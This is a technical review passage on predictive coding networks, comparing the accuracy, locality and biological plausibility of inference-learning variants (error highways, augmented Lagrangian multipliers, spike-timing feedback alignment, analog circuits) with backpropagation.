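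The loss from 4-bit numbers is small compared with the loss from making one network do both jobs, which is about 14 percentage points at full precision. Kinman and Žilić did not train a BP version, and the short training lowers all the absolute figures. They also kept a 32-bit master copy of the weights and did not reduce the precision of the gradients. The result supports 4-bit forward calculations, but a chip that also trains the network would need more than that.

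### Precision weighting and forward updates

Qi and colleagues keep ordinary inference but vary the precisions (the weights on the errors in the energy) over time. Their most successful scheme, spiking precision, raises a layer's precision from 1 to $1/\epsilon$ at the step when the output error first reaches it. This cancels the factor $\epsilon$ that would otherwise shrink the signal. In the ten-neuron chain, the lowest neuron would first move by 2 instead of $2 \times 10^{-10}$. A gentler scheme, decaying precision, gives each layer its highest precision when the error arrives, then lowers that precision exponentially.

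They pair this with a different weight update, the forward update, which compares a layer's target with its feedforward activity, $\hat h_n - h_n$. IL instead compares the target with the prediction from the target of the layer below. In the small network, the forward update makes the output error used for learning 2, as in BP, instead of 1. It also ignores how the lower layers are about to change, and accounting for that change was the source of IL's better coordination between layers.

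The two changes work much better together than apart. The table gives accuracies for a 10-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 and a 15-layer one on Tiny ImageNet:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IL | 72.8% | 23.0% |
| Spiking precision | 78.1% | 18.4% |
| Forward update | 87.3% | 31.6% |
| Both | 92.1% | 42.5% |
| Both, with frozen batch normalisation | 93.3% | 53.0% |
| BP | 92.2% | 44.5% |
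| BP, with batch normalisation | 92.7% | 53.2% |

Batch normalisation rescales activities using averages over a batch. Ordinary batch normalisation did not help PCNs much, perhaps because inference processes the same batch many times and distorts the running averages. Qi and colleagues freeze these averages during inference and update them only when the weights change.

In a 2024 study, Timothy Nest and Maxence Ernoult trained the 15-layer network with a hybrid of equilibrium propagation and BP. Qi and colleagues used no layers trained by BP, and their image task is the hardest on which a deep PCN has matched BP in the studies considered here.

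It is less clear why the method works. Qi and colleagues designed the precisions to even out the energy between layers, but the imbalance remained large even in their successful networks. The forward update alone gave most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 but less than half of it on Tiny ImageNet, where spiking precision without the forward update lowered accuracy. The method also needs a precision signal for every layer, timed to the layer's position in the network. It has to store each layer's feedforward activity until the weights change, which Qi and colleagues concede makes it less biologically plausible.

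### Direct routes for the error

Mohammadi and Ororbia give the output error its own connections to the hidden layers, which they call error highways. A fixed random matrix $V_n$ carries the output error straight to layer $n$ at every inference step:

$$\Delta\hat h_n = \epsilon\left(-e_n + f'(\hat h_n)\odot W_n^Te_{n+1} - \kappa V_ne_N\right)$$

The number $\kappa$ sets the strength of the highways. Their contribution does not shrink with depth, and the weight updates keep their usual local form. The network also rescales each layer's activity before passing it on, so that the activity neither fades nor explodes during the forward pass.

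There are no residual connections, so the input can't bypass untrained layers as it can in μPC. The comparison with ordinary IL uses the same network with $\kappa = 0$. Accuracies on handwritten digits, with 128 neurons per hidden layer, were as follows:

| Layers | Ordinary IL | Error highways | BP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| 8 | 92.1% | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| 16 | 35.5% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
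| 32 | 13.4% | 95.6% | 97.1% |
| 128 | 12.8% | 95.8% | 95.0% |

The highways must account for the difference, because ordinary IL falls almost to chance in an otherwise identical network. Increasing only their strength also raised a 64-layer network from near chance to good accuracy over a broad range of strengths, but accuracy fell again when the corrections became too large. Not every layer needs a highway. At 32 layers, connecting every second layer gave 94.9%, while connecting every tenth gave 84.0%, with large differences between runs.

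On FashionMNIST, the 128-layer network reached 82.1% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for BP. No method in the table benefited from extra depth, so the experiment shows that very deep PCNs can learn, but not that they are worth building for such easy tasks.

The random feedback also changes where the activities settle. As long as any output error remains, the highways push the activities away from the ordinary energy minimum, in directions initially unrelated to the forward weights. Random feedback can still be useful if the forward weights gradually align with it, as they did in the experiments of Lillicrap and colleagues. But the results that depend on IL's exact equilibrium, including the formula for the equilibrium energy, no longer apply directly.

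Direct Kolen–Pollack predictive coding is a related method that uses learned feedback. As Mohammadi and Ororbia describe it, the network makes one preliminary weight update in every layer before inference starts, using an error sent from the output through learned connections. This update changes the predictions but not the activities, so every layer has a non-zero error when inference begins, and a single inference step is then enough.

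This method saves a lot of computation, but it sends the output error directly to earlier layers only once. After that, the error signal must pass down layer by layer, and it fades as usual. The method has worked in a 3-layer fully connected network and a 9-layer VGG network, but these are too shallow to show whether one early correction is enough at 30 or 100 layers.

### Adding a memory of past errors

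In IL's energy, a mismatch between an activity and its prediction carries a penalty but can persist at rest. BP's forward pass allows no mismatch at all. Seely and Gould (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding*, enforce the exact match gradually, with a standard technique from constrained optimisation. Each hidden neuron gets a second variable, a multiplier, that adds up its prediction errors over the course of inference. With $m_n$ for the multipliers of layer $n$ and $\eta$ for their step size, the simplest version is

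$$\Delta\hat h_n = \epsilon\left(-(e_n + m_n) + f'(\hat h_n)\odot W_n^T(e_{n+1}+m_{n+1})\right), \qquad \Delta m_n = \eta\, e_n$$

The output layer has no multiplier, so $m_N = 0$. The weight update uses $e_{n+1} + m_{n+1}$ in place of the error alone. These computations use information only from neighbouring layers.

A multiplier stops changing only when its error is zero. Once the network settles, the activities have therefore returned to their feedforward values, and the multipliers hold the learning signal. In the small network with both step sizes at 0.1, the hidden neuron rises from 1 to about 1.75 and then returns to 1, while its multiplier rises to 2. Both weights then change by $2\alpha$, the same change as in BP. Yann LeCun pointed out in 1988 that multipliers of this kind equal BP's error terms, and Seely and Gould show that their procedure converges to these values in linear networks.

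With the running total, the error signal also crossed a 64-layer residual network with 32 neurons per layer faster than in ordinary IL, and it ended up more evenly spread. On FashionMNIST, the method matched BP at all the widths and depths tested, up to 128 layers. Its advantage over ordinary IL was clearest in deep, narrow networks, where the theory of very wide networks gives no reason to expect IL to behave like BP.

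Seely and Gould ran inference for two steps per layer. At a depth of 128, this requires about 65,000 matrix products per weight update, 170 times as many as BP. They have no guarantee that inference reaches the resting point in nonlinear networks, so the match with BP in those networks has only been shown experimentally.

Fixing the predictions during inference also produces BP's updates, but each neuron then has to store its feedforward activity. With this method, the neuron stores a running total of its errors instead. The drawback for learning behaviour is the same. Once inference has converged, the small network has BP's learning-rate threshold of 0.62, and the activities no longer show the result of learning in advance. Seely and Gould suggest letting the multipliers leak, so that old errors gradually lose their influence. The strength of the leak would then determine where the updates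 fall between BP's and IL's.

### The strongest results

The table lists each method's most demanding result and the part of its computation that stays local. "Neighbours" means a layer uses signals only from itself and the layers next to it.

| Method | Source | Network and task | Accuracy (BP) | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μPC | Innocenti and colleagues | 128 hidden layers, FashionMNIST | About 89% (similar) | Neighbours throughout |
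| ePC | Goemaere and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 68.5% (69.9%) | Weight updates only |
| 4-bit ePC | Kinman and Žilić | 6 layers, digits | 77.5–82.4% (not tested) | Weight updates only |
| Spiking precision and forward updates | Qi and colleagues | 15-layer VGG, Tiny ImageNet | 53.0% (53.2%) | Neighbours, plus a timing signal and stored feedforward activities |
| Error highways | Mohammadi and Ororbia | 128 layers, FashionMNIST | 82.1% (85.6%) | Neighbours, plus the output error |
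| Augmented Lagrangian | Seely and Gould | 128 layers, FashionMNIST | Matches BP | Neighbours, plus a stored multiplier per neuron |

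## Which biological requirements are met and which are not

IL's weight update avoids the main biological objection to BP because it uses only signals present at the synapse. The inference phase is harder to reconcile with the brain because it needs feedback connections that match the forward ones and cells that represent prediction errors, and it has to finish before the input changes.

### Local weight updates

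In the usual neural version of a PCN, value neurons hold the activities and error neurons hold the prediction errors. A forward synapse runs from a value neuron to an error neuron in the next layer. The plain update multiplies the activity on one side of this synapse by the error on the other. In some networks the update also contains the slope $f'$, but this depends only on the receiving neuron's total input, so Stenlund still counts the update as local to the neuron.

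The normalised update, which most of the strong stability results rely on, divides by the squared size of the whole presynaptic layer's activity, but a synapse has access to only one neuron in that layer. Other cells would have to add up the layer's activity and pass on the result. This is conceivable, since *Tightening the Biological Constraints on Gradient-Based Predictive Coding* (Alonso and Neftci, 2021) describes normalisation as a widespread computation in the brain. Still, the evidence that a synapse could carry out plain IL doesn't automatically extend to proximal IL, the version that learned at every learning rate tested.

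The activity update is less local than the weight update. Stenlund calls it local to the layer but not to the neuron, because a hidden neuron needs a weighted sum of the errors in the next layer. Neurons routinely sum weighted inputs, but this sum is difficult because its weights have to be the transposed forward weights.

### Feedback that changes activity

IL is consistent with the observation that feedback changes neural activity, and Song and colleagues' behavioural fits depend on such changes. Max and colleagues also cite some direct evidence, an analysis of recordings in living animals from pyramidal cells, a type of excitatory neuron, in layer 5 of the cortex. A strong influence of error signals fitted the cells' activity better than a weak one. This counts against models in which errors barely affect activity, but it doesn't favour IL over target learning, which also predicts a strong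 influence.

### Symmetric feedback weights

Basic IL has the same weight transport problem as BP. The small network (input 1, both weights 1, desired output 3) shows what a wrong feedback weight does. If this weight is −0.5 instead of 1, the hidden neuron settles where

$$-(\hat h_1 - 1) - 0.5\,(3 - \hat h_1) = 0$$

The solution is −1, but the correct target is 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the output falls from 1 to about −0.1 over the first four updates. It then recovers because both weights turn negative, which gives the upper weight the same sign as the feedback weight. The weights approach −3 and −1, which multiply to 3. The forward weights have aligned with the feedback, as in Lillicrap and colleagues' experiments with BP. But this solution needs a negative hidden activity, and a firing rate can't be negative.

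Alonso and Neftci tested random feedback in PCNs with two hidden layers of 300 neurons. They also tested the Kolen–Pollack method, which trains the feedback weights by applying the same change to each forward weight and its feedback counterpart, then shrinking both slightly. The shared change doesn't affect the difference between the two weights, but the shrinking reduces it. If each update shrinks the weights by 1%, the difference halves about every 69 updates.

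A PCN's wiring suits this method because the forward synapse runs from a value neuron to an error neuron and the feedback synapse runs the other way, so both have access to the same activity and error. The table shows test errors averaged over three runs. The last two rows use ratios to represent errors.

| Method | Handwritten digits | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| BP | 1.9% | 10.7% |
| IL, transposed weights | 2.0% | 10.9% |
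| IL, Kolen–Pollack feedback | 1.9% | 11.6% |
| IL, random feedback | 2.1% | 11.2% |
| IL, errors as ratios | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| IL, errors as ratios, random feedback | 2.2% | 11.6% |

A network of this size evidently doesn't need exact symmetry. The differences are too small and the runs too few to show which kind of feedback is best.

In *Relaxing the Constraints on Predictive Coding Models* (2020), Millidge, Seth and colleagues also trained the feedback weights with the same local changes as the forward weights, but without shrinking either. If both learn at the same rate, the initial difference between them never disappears, although it matters less as the part they share grows. On both image datasets, accuracy was almost identical to that of networks that used the transposed forward weights for feedback.

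Both versions assume that two synapses respond identically to the same signals. In *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem*, Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues (2026) consider this unrealistic because real synapses are noisy and differ from one another. They also note that random feedback scales poorly to deep networks.

### Learning symmetry from the timing of spikes

Gierlich and colleagues propose a rule that works without identical updates. If two neurons, A and B, excite each other and also fire at random, and the connection from A to B is the stronger one, B tends to fire sooner after A than A does after B. Both synapses are exposed to the same spikes, so each can detect the imbalance from the timing of those spikes.

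The rule weakens a synapse when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and strengthens it when the order is reversed. Ordinary Hebbian learning from spike timing does the opposite. If both the forward and feedback synapses follow the new rule, their strengths converge to a common value. If only the feedback synapse follows it, its strength converges to that of the forward synapse, which can still learn the task. Random firing is essential because it produces the range of time differences between spikes from which the synapses learn.

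Guerguiev, Kording and Richards (2019) tested a similar idea earlier in *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment*. They trained feedback weights from spikes, and their method outperformed random feedback on several image datasets. Gierlich and colleagues object that this approach needs separate periods of stimulation, whereas theirs can in principle run during ordinary learning. EBRAINS's *From brains to AI* describes a 2024 study by the same group in which synapses also used neural noise to learn matching feedback.

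An earlier version of the Bern paper, Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues' *Weight transport through spike timing for robust local gradients* (2025), describes tests on three image sets, including CIFAR-10. Backpropagation was the most accurate method, random feedback was the least accurate, and the spike-timing rule was in between, slightly ahead of Guerguiev and colleagues' rule and a version of Kolen–Pollack. The test was less biologically realistic than the rule itself, because an ordinary network learned the task, a separate spiking network aligned the feedback weights, and a computer copied weights between the two. The alignment covered only the three fully connected layers.

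The Bern group did not test IL, and its rule would need adapting. In a PCN, an error neuron subtracts the prediction it receives, so a positive forward weight inhibits it. The feedback synapse has to excite the value neuron by the same amount, but the Bern rule makes the two effects equal in both size and sign. An inhibitory cell between the two neurons could reverse one of the signs, but then the neurons would no longer be directly connected in both directions.

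### Representing errors with firing rates

Prediction errors can be negative, but firing rates can't. Alonso and Neftci describe three ways around this:

- Two groups of neurons can share the job, one firing when the activity is higher than predicted and the other when it is lower.
- A single neuron can fire at a baseline rate when there is no error, and above or below that rate when there is one.
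- A neuron can represent the ratio of activity to prediction, so that a value of 1 means no error.

The first two can carry exactly the same information as IL's original errors. The ratio code needs different update rules, which Alonso and Neftci derived and used for the last two rows of the table above.

Preventing the value neurons' activities from going below zero did not reduce accuracy on handwritten digits when the hidden layers used a sigmoid function, whose outputs are always positive. With tanh, whose outputs range from −1 to 1, accuracy dropped slightly, but adding a small constant to the predictions restored it.

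### The physiological evidence for error neurons

In 2021 Alonso and Neftci judged that much evidence was consistent with error neurons but none of it was particularly conclusive. More recent experiments provide stronger evidence. In *Differential modulation of positive and negative prediction errors by stimulus variability*, mice heard two sounds, each predicting a different touch to their whiskers. When the touch differed from the expected one, neurons in layer 2/3 of the parietal cortex responded in proportion to the difference. This held both for cells that signal more input than expected and for cells that signal less. IL needs a proportional response because its weight changes depend on the size of each error.

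In the usual oddball test, an unexpected sound interrupts a series of identical ones. *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions* explains that the response to the odd sound includes an ordinary sensory response. It may also include a response to the absence of the expected sound. Leaving out a predictable sound avoids this ambiguity because no new sound can account for the response. Some neurons in the auditory cortex do respond to such omissions.

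The location of these signals also fits, though the evidence is weaker. Many models place error neurons in the upper layers of the cortex and value neurons in the deeper ones. *Higher-level spatial prediction in natural vision across mouse visual cortex* reports that predictability had stronger effects in the upper layers when mice viewed natural images. Its authors say this supports such models only at face value, and note that their measure of predictability ignored which visual features each neuron prefers.

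A more general objection is that a cell's response to a mismatch doesn't reveal how the cell produces it. The review *The primate claustrum as a hub for precision weighting of prediction errors* warns that distinct mechanisms can produce similar responses. For example, a neuron whose response weakens as a sound repeats will respond more strongly to a new sound without comparing it to any prediction. Experimenters can influence the brain's predictions only indirectly, unlike the stimulus, which they can control.

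On balance, the recordings support the existence of cells that signal mismatches in both directions, in more than one brain area. They are much weaker evidence for IL, which also requires these signals to guide changes in the synapses that produced the prediction. Max and colleagues suggest testing the prediction that error neurons become less active as an animal learns. Value neurons are harder to identify because their activity may mix predictions with errors.

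### One-to-one wiring

Standard PCNs also connect each value neuron to its own error neuron. Millidge and colleagues find little physiological evidence for such regular pairs, and argue that they should have been easy to notice if the whole cortex used them. They replaced the pairs with connections from every value neuron to every error neuron in the same layer. When these connections had fixed random strengths, the network completely failed to learn. When a local rule trained the strengths, the network performed as well as the standard one if both used ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero, and slightly worse if both used tanh.

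The brain may instead have no separate error neurons. In dendritic models, each neuron calculates its error in one of its own branches, so value neurons don't have to be paired with error neurons. But current versions tend to need equally precise pairing between pyramidal and inhibitory cells.

Other models keep the error neurons but add realistic cell types. The model in *Cortical networks with multiple interneuron types generate oscillatory patterns during predictive coding* combines excitatory neurons with three kinds of inhibitory cell and has separate circuits for positive and negative errors. It shows that known cell types could calculate prediction errors, but does not establish that they do.

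### Activation derivatives

In nonlinear networks, the activity update contains the slope $f'$ of each neuron's activation function, and nobody knows whether neurons can easily calculate it. This is a minor problem for ReLU, because its slope is either 0 or 1.

Millidge and colleagues left the slopes out of all the updates. This made the updates mathematically wrong, but accuracy hardly changed, except for a small loss with tanh on FashionMNIST. Innocenti, whose version of IL avoids the slopes, describes the same results as a significant loss of performance. The published learning curves seem to fit Millidge and colleagues' description better, although the small loss occurred with tanh, which Innocenti also used.

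IL may be less robust when several requirements are relaxed together than when they are relaxed one at a time. Millidge and colleagues combined trained feedback weights, trained error connections and the removal of the activation function's slopes. Networks with tanh still reached high accuracy, slightly below the standard version, but networks with ReLU became unstable and diverged. All these networks had only two hidden layers, so the results don't show whether the combination would work in a deep network.

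### Two phases and a feedforward start

Incremental updates remove standard IL's need for a signal to start changing the weights. A brain might not need such a signal anyway if its synapses change much more slowly than the activity of its neurons.

Suppose the small network's weights change slowly all the time, while the hidden neuron's activity continuously moves to lower the energy. If the input and answer stay in place for ten of the neuron's time constants, the lower weight changes 95% as much as it would have if the neuron had been at its target throughout, and the upper weight changes 101% as much. The brief period before the neuron settles therefore has little effect on the weight changes.

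Before each example, a computer resets the activities to their feedforward values with a forward pass. A brain has no obvious way to do this, but it doesn't need a separate reset when the input comes before the outcome, as it does in many natural situations. For example, an animal sees a river before it finds out whether the river smells of salmon. Until the outcome arrives, nothing clamps the output, so inference brings the activities to their feedforward values. When the input and outcome arrive together, the activities start from wherever the last experience left them.

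Stenlund mentions another solution for PCNs that predict their input from the top down. In this hybrid model, a second, bottom-up network supplies the starting values in one pass, and ordinary inference then refines them. The brain would also need to train this second set of connections.

### Time to settle

Inference has to finish before the input changes much. Gierlich and colleagues estimate that even a single feedforward sweep takes about 20 milliseconds per layer, half for the neurons to respond and half for transmission. Five layers would take about 100 milliseconds.

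IL needs more than a single sweep. With a response time constant of 10 milliseconds and no transmission delays, the small network's hidden neuron would cover 99% of the distance to its target in about 23 milliseconds. In chains with all weights equal to 1, the slowest combination of activities would take about 79 milliseconds with three hidden neurons and 570 milliseconds with ten. Transmission delays would lengthen these times and could make the activities oscillate.

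Human eyes usually rest on one point for a few hundred milliseconds. A shallow hierarchy could therefore settle within a glance, but a chain of ten layers would not. Settling could be faster if consecutive inputs were similar, as Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley suggested, or if long-range connections let errors skip layers. These calculations use idealised chains, so they give only a rough idea of the time available to a brain.

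### When feedback arrives too rarely

A local error is useful only if it reaches the synapse often enough. *On the Stability of Learning* (Vastola, 2026) studies synapses that receive learning signals at random moments. In the model, each weight change is larger when the signals are rarer, to keep the average speed of learning the same.

For a single weight whose loss has curvature $s$, one signal changes the distance $d$ from the best value as follows:

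$$d_{\text{new}} = \left(1 - \frac{s}{\rho}\right)d_{\text{old}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average number of signals in a period of $1/\alpha$, the natural timescale of learning at rate $\alpha$. This is an explicit gradient step with $1/\rho$ in place of the learning rate, so learning is stable only if $\rho$ exceeds the critical rate $s/2$.

In Vastola's full model, the average weight always converges to the right value, but below the critical rate the variation around that average grows without limit, so signals that are correct on average are not enough for stable learning. In a two-layer nonlinear network that started near its solution, the loss diverged when the rate was 2% below the critical value. Learning still looked unstable at 30% above the critical value but was smooth at twice that value. Depth made little difference in simple linear chains.

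Vastola considers three remedies, each with a cost:

- Letting weights decay towards zero lowers the critical rate, but moves the final weights away from the best ones.
- Sharing information between neighbouring synapses also lowers it, but blurs the differences between their weights.
- Averaging recent signals does not bias the result, but it slows learning and helps stability only if the weights also decay.

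Vastola's analysis is general and does not treat IL separately. Applying its formula to the small network near the solution where both weights are $\sqrt3$ gives a critical $\rho$ of 1.5 for BP and 0.375 for IL. IL's value is lower because its equilibrium energy is flatter there, which also slows its learning. To learn as fast as BP near a solution, IL would need a higher learning rate, and it would then need feedback as often as BP does.

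### Analog hardware

Analog circuits share some of the brain's constraints, but they could also remove IL's main practical disadvantage, the amount of computation inference takes. The circuit's voltages can settle in all layers at once, so no steps have to be simulated. Sums also need no separate computation, because currents that meet at a junction add together.

Ordinary IL needs the slope $f'$ of the activation function. An electronic component may naturally produce a nonlinear response, but calculating its slope takes extra circuitry. With the squared error that ordinary IL uses, the slope multiplies the error signal. Innocenti's derivative-free version of IL, from September 2026, instead uses a matched error measure whose curvature, $1/f'$, cancels the slope, so it doesn't have to be calculated. For tanh at an input of 3, the slope is about 0.01, so ordinary IL would reduce the error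 signal to about 1% of its size, while the new version passes it on in full.

During inference, each neuron keeps track of a quantity $u$, and its activity is $f(u)$. In the proposed circuit, $u$ is the voltage across a capacitor. A resistor pulls this voltage towards the neuron's weighted input $a$, and a second current supplies the feedback:

$$RC\,\frac{du_i}{dt} = -u_i + a_i + \sum_j W_{ji}\,e_j$$

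$R$ is the resistance, $C$ is the capacitance, and the sum runs over the errors in the next layer. In the small network, which has no nonlinear function, the right-hand side is $-u + 1 + (3 - u)$. The voltage therefore settles at 2, the usual hidden target, with a time constant of $RC/2$. A smaller resistance or capacitance would make inference faster without changing the algorithm.

The design requires a smooth function that always increases, such as tanh or the sigmoid, which excludes ReLU. It still uses the transposed weights. Alonso and Neftci note that this means storing a second copy of each weight in hardware and keeping the two synchronised. Manufacturing differences make exact copies difficult, and Gierlich and colleagues note that calibration can't remove these differences completely. A rule that aligns the connections during operation could help. The University of Bern's *Novel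 learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) presents brain-inspired chips as a main application of the spike-timing rule, and says the aim is not to replace BP on conventional computers.

The circuit is a schematic for inference in a single neuron, and Innocenti has not built it. It doesn't specify how to produce the weighted sums, the errors and the adjustable weights, and it doesn't include learning. All the accuracy figures for this version of IL come from digital simulations. A real device would also have noise and mismatched components, and Innocenti writes that it is still largely unknown how to implement predictive coding on analog hardware. The expected gains in speed and energy have therefore not been measured on a working device.
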